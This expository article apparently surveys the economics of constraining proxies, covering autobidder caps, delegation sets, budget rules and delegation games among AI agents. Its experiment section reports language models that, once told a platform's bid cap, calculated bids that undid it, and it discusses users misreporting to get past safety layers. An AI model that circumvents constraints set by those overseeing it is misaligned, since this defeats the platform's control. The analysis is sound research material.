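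The proof works only if a* is unique. Suppose an autobidder can bid only 50 or 150 for the advertiser with value 200, who earns 25 either way, and let a* be 150. A constraint that replaces the honest bid of 150 with 50, while some other report still produces 150, has all three properties. This is possible only because the advertiser earns the same from both bids.

### Dividing the loss

The constraint loss is the fall in the best reachable payoff that a constraint causes. Together with W, it accounts for everything that an honest principal loses relative to the best action in the original range:

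best original payoff − honest constrained payoff = (best original payoff − best constrained payoff) + (best constrained payoff − honest constrained payoff).

The first bracket is the constraint loss and the second is W. The soft cap has a constraint loss of 0 and a W of 4.32, while the hard cap at 40 has a constraint loss of 12.00 and a W of 0. Both terms can be positive at once, for example if the autobidder accepts reports only up to 300. Its highest bid is then 150, which the soft cap reduces to 84. The advertiser can recover 3.47 of the 4.32 by reporting 300, and the remaining 0.85 is constraint loss.

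If the proxy's original range was already too narrow, the out-of-reach loss comes on top:

total shortfall = out-of-reach loss + constraint loss + W.

The autobidder that bids a quarter of the stated value and accepts reports up to 320 illustrates all three terms. Without a cap, the advertiser with value 200 has an out-of-reach loss of 1.33 and a W of 7.00. A hard cap at 60 doesn't change the advertiser's honest bid of 50, so its honest payoff stays at 25 and its total shortfall at 8.33. But the cap lowers the best bid it can get by lying from 80 to 60. The out-of-reach loss remains 1.33, the constraint loss is 4.00, and W falls to 3.00.

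The cap at 60 does not hurt an honest advertiser, but it still counts as binding in Dube's sense because the honest bid already fell short of the best reachable one. A positive W under a constraint is therefore evidence against the constraint only if the proxy was loyal without it. A cap can even remove a reason to lie. When an advertiser with value 200 reports it honestly, the autobidder that bids three quarters of the stated value bids 150, and a hard cap at 100 lowers that to exactly the bid the advertiser wants.

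Dube also puts a lower bound on the two losses that a constraint can cause. Suppose every reachable action at a distance of at least ε from a* earns at least δ less than a* does. If the constraint moves the honest action that far from a*, then

constraint loss + W ≥ δ.

This follows from the previous equation because the two losses add up to the shortfall of the honest constrained action. It holds even if a* is not unique. In the first-price example, a bid of b earns (b − 100)²/300 less than the best bid, so moving the honest bid by 10 costs 0.33, moving it by 36 costs 4.32, and moving it by 60 costs 12.00.

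Dube calls the bound a conservation law and argues that a designer can choose the form of the loss but not its total. This holds for a given displacement of the honest action, as the soft cap and the hard cap at 64 illustrate. But the designer usually chooses the displacement too, and where the payoff is nearly flat around its peak, the principal loses very little from a modest constraint, whichever form the loss takes.

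### Clipping an action or choosing within the limits

Both caps limit the bid after the autobidder has chosen it, which engineers call clipping. The designer could instead give the proxy a fixed set of permitted actions and let it choose the best one for the reported type. Such a proxy is loyal within that set, so W is zero whatever the set contains. The principal's only loss is the constraint loss, which is positive if the set excludes a*.

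A clip does as well only if it happens to produce the best permitted action. Suppose a firm tells its purchasing software how many units it wants, and the software orders that number. The firm makes $100 on 100 units, which fill a lorry, and $50 on 30 units, which fill a van. It makes only $20 on 40 units, because they need a second van. If head office clips every order at 40, the firm makes $20 when it honestly requests 100 units, but would make $50 by falsely requesting 30. The constraint loss is $50 and W is $30. Software that knew the limit and the firm's profits would respond to the honest request by ordering 30, which would leave the constraint loss at $50 but reduce W to zero.

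The hard cap on bids avoids this problem because the advertiser's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that its payoff rises steadily up to its best bid and falls steadily after it. Novikov presents a theorem by Moulin about groups of people with single-peaked preferences who must settle on one point on a scale. The theorem covers rules that treat everyone alike and use only each person's favourite point. Honesty is always optimal under such a rule exactly when the rule picks the median of the favourite points and a set of fixed numbers, with one more fixed number than there are people. With a single person, the rule picks the median of her favourite point and two fixed numbers, a floor and a ceiling, so she gets her favourite point unless it lies outside them. A soft cap doesn't have this form, so it gives somebody with single-peaked preferences a reason to lie.

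Designers of automatic controllers also have to choose between clipping and constrained choice. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) describes a common filter for controllers that learn by trial and error. The filter replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, without accounting for the effect on long-term performance. An alternative method considers only safe actions and picks the one with the highest estimated long-term value. In theory this can find the best safe policy, but the calculation is generally nonconvex, so a search can get stuck on an action that is better only than those close to it. A designer may therefore use clipping, which is much easier to compute.

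Restricting a proxy's options keeps honesty optimal only if the principal cannot improve those options by lying. Suppose a platform lets a loyal autobidder bid either a quarter of the reported value or all of it. If an advertiser with value 200 reports honestly, the options are 50 and 200, and the autobidder picks 50, for a payoff of 25. If the advertiser reports 400, the options are 100 and 400, and the autobidder picks 100, for a payoff of 33.33. The autobidder picks the best bid for the reported value each time, but the advertiser still gains W = 8.33 by lying because the report changes the menu.

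Principals also need to understand that honesty is optimal. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* reports that people often misreport in matching systems that reward honesty, possibly because the usual descriptions don't make clear why honesty is optimal. A platform with a hard cap could explain why in one sentence: "The software will choose the best bid up to 40 for the value you enter."

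A budget also constrains a proxy. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* announced a change, starting on 17 August 2026, for campaigns limited by their budgets. In Google's example, an advertiser has set a target of $10 per sale but has been getting sales for $5. Under the new system, its cost per sale moves towards $10 unless it lowers the target to $5. A budget of $100 a day buys 20 sales at $5 each, but only 10 at $10.

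The old software seems to have used a tight budget to buy the cheapest sales available, much like a proxy making the best choice within its limits. The new software aims for the stated target whatever the budget. Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* explains that the old behaviour confused advertisers and made results unpredictable when they changed their budgets. Advertisers who cannot raise their budgets can switch to a strategy that has no target and seeks as many sales as the budget will buy, so the software again makes the best choice within a limit.

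Whether a target of $5 is a false report depends on what the target means. If it is the most the advertiser would pay on average, an advertiser willing to pay $10 has to understate it to set a target of $5. But Google defines the target as the average amount the advertiser would like to pay, and an advertiser who can get sales for $5 would presumably like to pay that.

### Twenty-five language models under a cap

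Dube's experiment of July 2026 used 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model bid for one client in the first-price auction from the examples. Dube applied the soft cap to the bids without showing it to the models. The clients' true values were 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300. Each model received 25 different reports, from 50 to 650, and Dube compared the payoff from an honest report with the highest payoff from any other report.

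Average W was positive for every model, ranging from 2.24 to 5.79, and the best report averaged 1.2 to 1.8 times the client's true value. The seventeen models with the top figure all bid half the reported value, up to a ceiling of 300. For these models, the best report rose from 1.25 times the true value for a client with value 100 to twice the true value for clients with the two highest values.

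The figure of 5.79 is therefore a property of the cap. It can be calculated without running a language model, since any bidder who bids half the reported value under this cap will produce it. The experiment shows that most of the models can find the best bid in a simple auction and that they respond predictably to an inflated report. A model can also score lower by bidding worse. One that bid three quarters of the value would bid 150 for a client with value 200. The cap would reduce this to 84, and W would be only 0.85 because the two errors would partly cancel.

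With many proxies, the first-price format itself gives users a reason to lie, so Dube repeated the test on five models with second-price rules. All five bid the reported value, as they should under those rules, which left the cap as the only reason to misreport. The best report still averaged 1.54 times the true value. An honest client lost an average of 18.4 relative to the best uncapped bid, and misreporting could recover 5.44 of that. The breakdown by value follows from the cap and the models' bids, and it is very uneven.

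| Client's value | First-price W | Second-price loss from honesty | Recoverable by misreporting (W) | Constraint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 0.03 |
| 150 | 1.47 | 7.26 | 7.20 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 4.32 | 15.36 | 10.13 | 5.23 |
| 250 | 8.67 | 26.46 | 7.73 | 18.73 |
| 300 | 14.40 | 40.56 | 0 | 40.56 |

The models never bid more than 300, and the cap reduces a bid of 300 to 144, so no report can produce a bid above 144. Under second-price rules, a client with value 150 can come close to its best bid by lying. A client with value 300 already gets 144 by being honest, so it has no reason to lie, and a check for misreporting alone would miss it even though the cap hurts it most.

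Dube then compared clipping with constrained choice. In one test, the five models picked from a menu of a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the reported value. In another, Dube disclosed the soft cap's formula and asked the models to account for it when bidding.

| Model | W with hidden soft cap | W with menu | W with disclosed soft cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.77 | 9.39 | 9.50 |
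| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.79 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.79 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 5.79 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 5.79 | 0 | 8.98 |

With the menu, four of the models always chose half the reported value, so their clients had no reason to lie. GPT-4o chose three quarters instead, and still did so in 14 of 15 trials when Dube shuffled the options, so their order doesn't explain its mistake. Its client would have done best to report about two thirds of the true value. GPT-4o had bid close to half the value when it could name any bid, so the menu made it a worse proxy.

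Dube concludes that whether honesty remains optimal depends on where a constraint is placed. The menu test only partly supports this, because the menu restricts very little. It always includes half the reported value, which is the best bid for an honest client, so a competent model loses nothing by using it. The soft cap, by contrast, shrinks the honest bid for every client in the study. A closer test would give the models a fixed menu that excluded the best bid for some clients, and check whether they chose the best remaining bid.

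The test with the disclosed formula kept the cap and changed only the information given to the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 calculated which bid to submit so that the cap would reduce it to roughly the right amount. The other three got the arithmetic wrong and served their clients worse than when they were not told about the cap. By undoing the cap themselves, the two successful models gave their clients no reason to misreport. This is good for the clients, but it defeats the cap if the platform introduced it to lower bids.

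Dube rescored the original bids of all 25 models under a hard cap at 40. W was zero for every model, and the average constraint loss was 16.2. The lowest client value was 100, so even a model that bid rather badly would have exceeded 40 and had its bid capped at the same level as the others. A cap this tight therefore makes honesty optimal partly because it stops the proxy's skill from affecting the bid.

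### Constraints that protect other people

W and constraint loss reflect only the principal's interests. That suits a cap that serves only the principal, but people often constrain a proxy to protect someone else. Suppose the advertiser has value 200, its autobidder bids half the reported value, and each unit of the bid above 40 does 0.3 units of harm to people outside the auction.

| Constraint and report | Final bid | Advertiser's payoff | Harm to others | Payoff minus harm |
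|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, honest | 100 | 33.33 | 18.00 | 15.33 |
| Soft cap, honest | 64 | 29.01 | 7.20 | 21.81 |
| Soft cap, reports 380 | 100 | 33.33 | 18.00 | 15.33 |
| Hard cap at 40 | 40 | 21.33 | 0 | 21.33 |
| Hard cap at 55 | 55 | 26.58 | 4.50 | 22.08 |

If advertisers are honest, the soft cap does slightly better than the hard cap at 40. But under the soft cap, the advertiser gains 4.32 by lying and adds 10.80 to the harm. "Capability-preserving" here means that the harmful bid is still available to anyone who misreports. A designer who expects misreporting should prefer a hard cap and accept the constraint loss. The best hard cap for this advertiser is 55, where one more unit of bid would add as much harm as profit.

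Dube extends the argument to language models and suggests, as an interpretation, that some users have a reason to misdescribe what they want when a safety layer changes a model's answer but leaves the original answer attainable. The experiment does not test this, because Dube wrote the cap and applied it to the models' bids from outside. It also cannot show whether a safety layer prevents enough harm to justify the burden it puts on users.

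### Several principals under the same constraint

When several principals face the same constraint, their lies can cancel out. Suppose the soft cap applies to two advertisers with values of 200 and 150, who use value-faithful autobidders in a second-price auction. If both report honestly, the cap reduces their bids to 104 and 84, and the first advertiser wins and pays 84. The second could instead report 315, which the cap reduces to 150, and win at a price of 104, although the first values the item more. If the first responds by reporting 440, the bids are 200 and 150, and it wins and pays 150, as it would without the cap.

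Dube proves this in general for auctions with a dominant strategy. If a constraint leaves every principal's dominant action reachable, the game still has an equilibrium with the same winners, payments and revenue as without the constraint, and only the reports change. But until every principal has learned to inflate their reports, the cap favours those who understand it over those who report honestly.

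A supplier faces a version of this problem when customers order more than it can deliver. Suppose it has 100 units and three shops want 20, 50 and 80. If the supplier cuts every order in proportion, the shops get 13.3, 33.3 and 53.3. The smallest shop can get the 20 units it wants by ordering 32.5, but that reduces the other shops' shares further and gives them more reason to inflate their own orders. Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, found that this game may have no equilibrium, in which case a shop can justify any order above its needs.

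The alternative is uniform allocation, which gives every shop the same hard cap, set at the level that uses up the supply. In the example the cap is 40, so the shops get 20, 40 and 40. A shop that wants more than 40 cannot raise the cap by ordering more. Lariviere and Cachon show that this game always has exactly one equilibrium, in which every shop orders what it wants. Novikov cites Sprumont's 1991 result that no other rule makes honesty optimal, treats the shops alike and leaves no way to help one shop without hurting another.

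Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, show that no rule that makes shops order honestly also maximizes the shops' total profit. Switching to a rule that induces honest orders can lower profits for the supplier and even for the shops. A supplier may also build more capacity under a rule that invites inflated orders.

People may also inflate their orders less than the theory predicts. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium*, volunteers were paid by results to play two shops whose supplier cut orders proportionally. They inflated substantially less than they would have in equilibrium, which the paper attributes to people not optimizing perfectly. A positive W therefore gives people a reason to misreport, but it is a poor predictor of how much they will.

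A constraint can also do harm without giving anyone a reason to lie. In Dube's example, the stag hunt, two players each choose to hunt stag or hare. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, while a player who hunts stag gets 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise. Each player has one of two equally likely types, which do not affect the payoffs, and the player's proxy hunts stag for one type and hare for the other.

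If the other player reports honestly, its proxy is equally likely to hunt either animal. Hunting hare then earns 3 and hunting stag earns 2 on average, so hare is the best action for both types. A constraint that turns every choice of stag into hare leaves each player's best action reachable and gives neither a reason to misreport. But without the constraint, both players could report the type that leads their proxies to hunt stag. Neither would then gain by changing its report, and their joint payoff would be 8. With the constraint, both must hunt hare, for a joint payoff of 6.

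The joint payoff falls from 8 to 6 only if the players would otherwise have coordinated on stag. If both had reported their types honestly, their proxies would often have chosen different animals and the joint payoff would have averaged 5, so the same constraint helps honest players.

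## How much freedom to give a proxy that knows more

Until now, the principal has held the private information and has chosen what to report. In many arrangements, though, the proxy knows more. A head office that sends a manager into a new market doesn't know how much is worth investing there, so it has no type to report. The manager will find out, but he may prefer bigger projects than head office does. Head office can still decide which investments he may choose from.

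The economist Bengt Holmström opened the study of this problem in his doctoral thesis in the late 1970s. The principal commits to a set of permitted actions, called a delegation set. The proxy then observes the state of the world and takes the permitted action it likes best, and no payment depends on its choice. A cap on a biased proxy's actions can help the principal, whereas a cap on a loyal proxy's can hurt the principal but not help, unless someone else reacts to it.

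### The uniform example

Let s be head office's ideal investment in millions of dollars, equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The manager's ideal is s + b, where b is his bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual investment and its own ideal.

With full freedom, the manager always invests b too much, so head office's loss is b². If head office ignores him and always invests 1/2, its expected loss is the variance of s, which is 1/12.

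Now suppose head office caps the investment at c. The manager invests s + b when that is below the cap and c otherwise. States below c − b therefore cost b², and higher states cost (c − s)². The expected loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The slope of the expected loss with respect to the cap c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. At this cap, the loss is b² − 4b³/3 for any bias b up to 1/2. With b = 0.1, the loss is 0.0100 under full freedom, 0.0833 under the fixed action and 0.0087 under the best cap, 0.9.

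Under that cap, the manager invests the maximum whenever s is above 0.8. The average s in those cases is 0.9, so the cap is right on average when it binds.

The loss consists of a bias loss and an information loss. For each action the proxy takes, the bias loss is the squared gap between that action and the average of the states in which the proxy takes it. The information loss is the variance of those states, and it arises because the proxy responds in the same way to different circumstances. Full freedom causes only bias loss, while the fixed action causes only information loss. The best cap has a bias loss of b² in the lowest 1 − 2b of the states and an information loss of (2b)²/12 in the rest.

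| Bias b | Loss with full freedom | Best cap | Bias loss under cap | Information loss under cap | Total under cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.90 | 0.0080 | 0.0007 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.75 | 0.0313 | 0.0104 | 0.0417 |
| 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.60 | 0.0320 | 0.0427 | 0.0747 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

Giving the manager full freedom is worse than taking the fixed action once b exceeds about 0.29. Delegating to him with the best cap is still better than the fixed action until b reaches 0.5, when that cap leaves him no discretion.

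### Ranges with gaps

A cap permits every action below it. Head office could instead permit some low investments and some high ones but nothing in between. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, give conditions under which a single unbroken interval is best. One of them uses the "backward bias", which is the probability that the state is below s, multiplied by the gap between the proxy's ideal action at s and the action the principal would choose if it knew only that the state was below s. As *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates the result, no set with gaps is optimal if the backward bias is strictly convex in s. In the uniform example it equals

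s × (s + b − s/2) = s²/2 + bs,

which is strictly convex, so head office can't improve on the cap by adding gaps.

Alonso and Matouschek also show that their conditions for an interval hold when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. How much alignment is sufficient depends on the distribution of states. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example with b = 0.1 in which no cap is optimal. In the terms used here, s is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability. If head office permits only those two investments, the manager picks 0.4 in the low state, because his ideal of 0.5 is closer to 0.4 than to 0.9, and 0.9 in the high state, so head office loses nothing. The best cap, 0.9, lets him invest 0.5 in the low state, and head office loses 0.005 on average across the two states. Banning investments between 0.4 and 0.9 still helps if s can take any value but is nearly always close to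 0.4 or 0.9.

Courts use gaps for a similar reason. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, describe juries that would rather compromise on a lesser charge than fail to agree. A judge rules out this compromise by telling jurors to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence.

Anesi and Seidmann also find that a principal may do better with a proxy who knows less. Suppose b = 0.1 and s is again uniform, but the manager can tell only which quarter of the range s lies in. Head office permits four investments, one at the midpoint of each quarter. The manager would like to invest 0.1 more than the midpoint, but the next permitted investment is 0.25 higher, so he chooses the midpoint. The loss is the variance within a quarter, 0.0052, compared with 0.0087 for a fully informed manager under the best cap. A fully informed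 manager with the same four options would choose the next one up whenever s was close enough to it.

### Dube's advice on range

Dube concludes from a model of misreporting that principals who can't be sure of their proxy's loyalty should reveal enough about themselves to put their best action within the proxy's reach "and no more", because any extra range turns into within-range regret (W).

Extra W does harm when the proxy uses it for its own ends, as Holmström's proxy does, but it isn't harmful in itself. An honest advertiser, for example, was no worse off when the quarter-bidding autobidder accepted more reports. Dube links the rule to Holmström's problem and compares W to the proxy's bias, but in that problem the principal doesn't know its best action, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

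If head office permits that whole range and nothing above it, its loss in the uniform example is b² − 2b³/3. Whatever the bias, this limit achieves half the improvement that the best cap achieves over full freedom. With b = 0.1, the loss is 0.0093. To get the other half, head office has to exclude investments above 0.9, although each would be its best action in some state. Permitting them would help when s is very high, but the manager would also choose them when s is lower.

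The rule can do much worse when there are few states. Suppose s is either 0 or 1, with even odds, and b = 0.6.

| Permitted investments | Manager's choice when s = 0 | Manager's choice when s = 1 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 and 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.01 |

In the last two rows, the manager is indifferent between the options when s = 0, and the table shows the case where he takes the lower one. Permitting only head office's two best actions is the worst policy here, because the manager always picks the higher one. The best policy permits 1.1, which is more than head office would ever want to invest. Anesi and Seidmann suggest that tenure may work like this. A university that makes its dean offer overly generous terms to good candidates gives the dean a reason to dismiss weak ones.

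Dube's rule is sound when the principal knows its best action, but such a principal has no need of the proxy's knowledge.

### When the principal doesn't know the odds

The best cap depends on how likely each state is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes the principal doesn't know these probabilities and looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. Among fixed sets of permitted actions, allowing everything from 0 to 1 is optimal if the bias b is at most 1/2, and the worst-case loss is then b². If b is larger, the principal should always take the action 1/2. No responsive set can guarantee a loss below b², because in some state the biased proxy's preferred action is permitted.

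The cap at 1 − b has the same worst-case loss, because it never leaves the action more than b away from s. A head office that sets this cap because it assumes the states are uniform therefore doesn't increase its worst-case loss if that assumption is wrong.

Choosing the permitted set at random can lower the worst loss. With b = 1/2, the best fixed set has a worst loss of 0.25. Suppose head office permits only an investment of 1/4 with probability 1/3, and anything from 1/2 to 1 otherwise. The single option performs badly in high states and the range in low ones, so mixing them lowers the worst loss to 0.1875. The best random rule lowers it to 0.166. That rule always permits an investment of 0.408, never permits anything between 0.408 and 0.592, and sometimes adds a range above the gap with randomly chosen endpoints. He and colleagues compare this to companies that keep spending at a routine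 level until a project clears a hurdle and then allow far more.

Randomizing matters mainly when the bias is large. With a bias of b = 0.1, the best random rule improves on the best fixed set by only about 0.01 per cent. Randomizing also helps a principal who can't measure the bias. He and colleagues show that if the principal knows only an upper limit on b, the random rule designed for that limit is still optimal in the worst case.

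Jia studies a principal who knows the average state but nothing else about the distribution. If the average is high enough relative to the bias, the best rule is to draw a cap at random and announce it before the proxy chooses. This guarantees the principal more than any fixed cap does, though Jia concedes that lotteries over legal caps are uncommon in practice.

### Delegating or asking for advice

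Head office could also keep the decision and ask the manager what he knows. But if it always followed his advice, he would overstate s by b. With b = 0.1 and uniform states, he can credibly convey only whether s is below or above 0.3. Head office then invests 0.15 or 0.65. At s = 0.3 his ideal investment is 0.4, halfway between the two, so he has no reason to misreport which side of 0.3 s is on. The expected loss is 0.0308, about three times the loss from full freedom.

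*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal prefers delegating to asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In its uniform example, where b measures the conflict of interest, advice becomes useless once b reaches 0.25, but giving the proxy full freedom is still better than the principal deciding alone until b reaches about 0.29.

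Delegation works only if the principal does not overrule the proxy. When a manager with b = 0.1 invests 0.6, head office can infer that s is 0.5 and would like to cut the investment. If the manager expected the cut, he would ask for more, and head office would again be relying on unreliable advice. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

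The same comparison applies to handing a decision to an AI system. The expected loss is b² if the AI has full freedom, and if the person decides alone, it is the variance left after they have learned what they can. In the model from *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people facing hard problems have such noisy information that a biased, unpersonalized AI chooses more accurately than they do. People who misjudge its bias may still delegate the wrong decisions. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) adds that being willing to delegate every decision requires near-perfect alignment, but delegating particular kinds of decision can be rational with much less.

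### Several decisions at once

A principal who delegates many decisions can limit them jointly. Frankel (2014), in *Aligned Delegation*, looks for rules that protect a principal who doesn't know how its proxy is biased. The aim is for every kind of proxy to act as if it shared the principal's preferences.

Suppose the manager chooses investments for N projects and must spend a fixed total K. He wants to add the same b to every project, but the total doesn't allow it. The best he can do is to invest

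sᵢ + (K − Σs)/N

in project i, where Σs is the sum of the N states. The bias b has dropped out, and head office would divide K in the same way. If the states are independent and uniform and K = N/2, the expected loss per project is the variance of the average state, 1/(12N). With ten projects this is 0.0083, slightly less than the 0.0087 from capping each project separately at b = 0.1. Head office also doesn't need to know b, which it does to set the caps.

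Frankel compares this budget to a school's rule that a teacher may give any grades with a class average of 3.0. The rule fails if the teacher has another kind of bias, such as a wish to give everyone a B. When the school knows only that the teacher wants better students to get higher grades, the safest rule is for the teacher to rank the students and the school to fix the grade for each rank in advance. This gives the teacher even less freedom, since an exceptional class gets the same grades as a poor one.

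A cap on total spending can make delegation worthwhile when separate caps on each project can't. With a bias of b = 0.5, the best cap on a single project leaves the manager no discretion and results in a loss of 0.0833. If he has two projects and may spend up to 1 in total, the loss per project halves to 0.0417. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that a cap on the total is optimal for two uniform decisions when the bias is at least 1/2. For smaller biases, the best set of permitted decisions has a more complicated shape. *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) finds that caps across decisions still come close to the principal's ideal when there are many independent decisions.

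### Learning what to permit

So far the principal has known which options the proxy has, or at least their range. In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018), the proxy draws its options at random and proposes one. If the principal knows the distribution, it can secure at least half of what it would get by seeing every option itself. If it doesn't, it can do arbitrarily badly in a single round.

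*Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who learns over many rounds. Its example is a client who regularly hires through an online labour platform. Suppose the platform has three workers, worth 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to the client and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 to the platform.

The client begins by accepting anyone, and the platform proposes the 0.3 worker. In each later round the client accepts only someone better than the last worker, so it gets the 0.6 worker, then the 0.9 worker. When it asks for someone better than 0.9, the platform has nobody to propose, so the client goes back to requiring 0.9. Compared with requiring 0.9 from the start, it has lost 0.6 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.9 = 1.8, however many rounds follow.

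This works if the platform thinks only about the current round. A platform that plans ahead could propose nobody in the second round. It would give up 0.4, but the client would conclude that the 0.3 worker was the best available, and the platform would earn 0.5 in every later round instead of 0.2. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that if the proxy cares about future rounds as much as the present one, no learning method can guarantee that the principal's average loss shrinks to zero.

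If the proxy discounts the future, the principal can protect itself by delaying its response. Suppose the platform values each round at 90% of the one before, and the client waits 40 rounds before acting on what it has seen. If the platform refuses to propose an acceptable worker, it loses at least 0.2 now. Anything it gains after 40 rounds is worth at most about 0.15 today, so refusing leaves it worse off. The client learns up to about 40 times more slowly, but its total loss still doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

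The remedy works only if the proxy loses something by hiding a good option. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that no method works if the platform earns almost nothing from its best worker, because it would then lose almost nothing by hiding that worker. When the options' values vary randomly from round to round, the client has to test different minimum standards repeatedly. Under further assumptions, its total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so its average loss per round still shrinks. *Learning to Lead* (2025) uses the same delay for a principal who does not initially know either side's payoffs or how common each type of proxy is.

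### When the proxy makes contracts

Some proxies don't choose the final action themselves. For example, a purchasing division may offer a menu of terms to a supplier, who has its own private information and picks from the menu. Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Delegated Contracting*, study a principal who can't talk to the supplier and can only restrict which menus the division may offer.

They find that the principal can achieve an outcome this way if and only if a central mechanism could achieve it under two conditions. The division must be willing to take part and report honestly given what it expects of the supplier. The supplier must be willing to do so even after learning what the division knows. The supplier's condition is stricter because a menu can reveal the division's information. For example, the supplier may infer from generous terms for large orders that the division needs a lot,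 which a central mediator could keep secret.

The stricter condition sometimes costs nothing. A manufacturer selling through a retailer can earn as much as it would from an optimal auction between the retailer and the customer if it controls the resale price and promises to buy back unsold goods. For a division that likes to overspend, the best restriction is again a kind of cap. Under additional assumptions about the supplier's costs, the organization can set a maximum price for each quantity and let the division offer any menu of prices below those maximums.

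In other cases no restriction is good enough. Suppose two people own equal shares of a business that each values at somewhere between 0 and 100, all equally likely. One, acting as the proxy, names a price for the whole business, and the other chooses whether to buy or sell a half share at half that price. The business is certain to go to whoever values it more only if the proxy names its true value. But a proxy that values the business at 80 makes no profit by naming 80, while naming 65 gives it an expected profit of 2.25, the most it can get. If the other owner values the business at between 65 and 80, that owner then buys it, even though the proxy values it more.

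Thereze and Vaidya prove that no restriction on the proxy's offers can guarantee an efficient result here without a subsidy, whatever share of the business each of the two owners holds. A central mechanism can guarantee an efficient result without a subsidy when the shares are similar enough.

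## Several principals and several proxies

The earlier sections mostly cover losses to one principal at a time. When many principals delegate at once, each proxy can serve its own principal well while the principals do badly as a group. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies how the whole group fares. In a delegation game, every principal has one proxy, and only the proxies act. Each outcome has one set of payoffs for its value to the principals and another for how well it meets the goals the proxies pursue in practice.

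### Two cars and two roads

In the main example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. Each car scores the autobahn at 6 points and the beachfront at 2. If both cars take the same road, each loses 3 points on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The passengers have their own preferences.

| First car | Second car | Cars' scores | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' average |
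|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

Each car scores higher on the autobahn whatever the other car does, so both take it. The passengers then average 2.5 instead of the 5 they would get if the first car took the beachfront.

The first car's choice is a failure of control, because its passenger would rather be on the beachfront. This car has the wrong goal, but it would also be a failure of control if a car had the right goal and miscalculated the best route.

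Cooperation could fail even if the passengers had the same goals as their cars. Both cars would then serve their passengers faithfully by taking the autobahn, and each passenger would get a payoff of 3. If the cars took turns on the beachfront, each passenger would average 4. The cars may fail to take turns because they can't plan together, or because their goals conflict, since each does best with the autobahn to itself.

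Principals can lose almost everything even when they have perfect control over their proxies. Suppose two principals in a prisoner's dilemma each earn 0.95 if both proxies cooperate and 0.05 if both defect, while a proxy that defects alone earns 1 for its principal and leaves the other with nothing. Loyal and skilled proxies both defect, so each principal earns 0.90 less than if both had cooperated. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss in such a game can be arbitrarily close to the full range of payoffs.

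*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more broadly that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, but concedes that none of the studies it cites established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The proof avoids that weakness by assuming perfect alignment.

### Comparing preferences on one scale

A car that scores the four outcomes 30, 60, 20 and 0 behaves exactly like one that scores them 3, 6, 2 and 0. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't change its behaviour either. The raw difference between a car's scores and its passenger's payoffs therefore says nothing about how far their preferences differ. Sourbut and colleagues first shift each scale to a common centre c and divide it by its size m:

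normalized payoff = (payoff − c)/m.

In the worked example, c is the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoffs, and m is the distance from the midpoint to either end, so each set of rescaled payoffs runs from −1 to 1. The first car has c = 3 and m = 3, and its payoffs, in the order of the table, become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1. Its passenger's payoffs run from 2 to 4, which gives c = 3 and m = 1, and the rescaled payoffs are −1, 0, 1 and 0.

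### The four measures

Individual alignment compares a proxy's preferences with its principal's:

individual alignment = 1 − ½ × (distance between their normalized payoffs).

In the worked example, the distance is the largest gap at any outcome. The first car's largest gap is 4/3, at the outcome its passenger likes best, so its alignment is 1/3. The second car's largest gap is 1/3, so its alignment is 5/6. Alignment is 1 when preferences are identical and 0 when they are opposite.

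The scores depend on the distance measure. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues centre each scale on its mean and use the ordinary Euclidean distance, which would give the two cars scores of 0.24 and 0.90. The largest-gap version is easier to follow, but it wrongly gives a score of 0 to some preferences that are not fully opposite.

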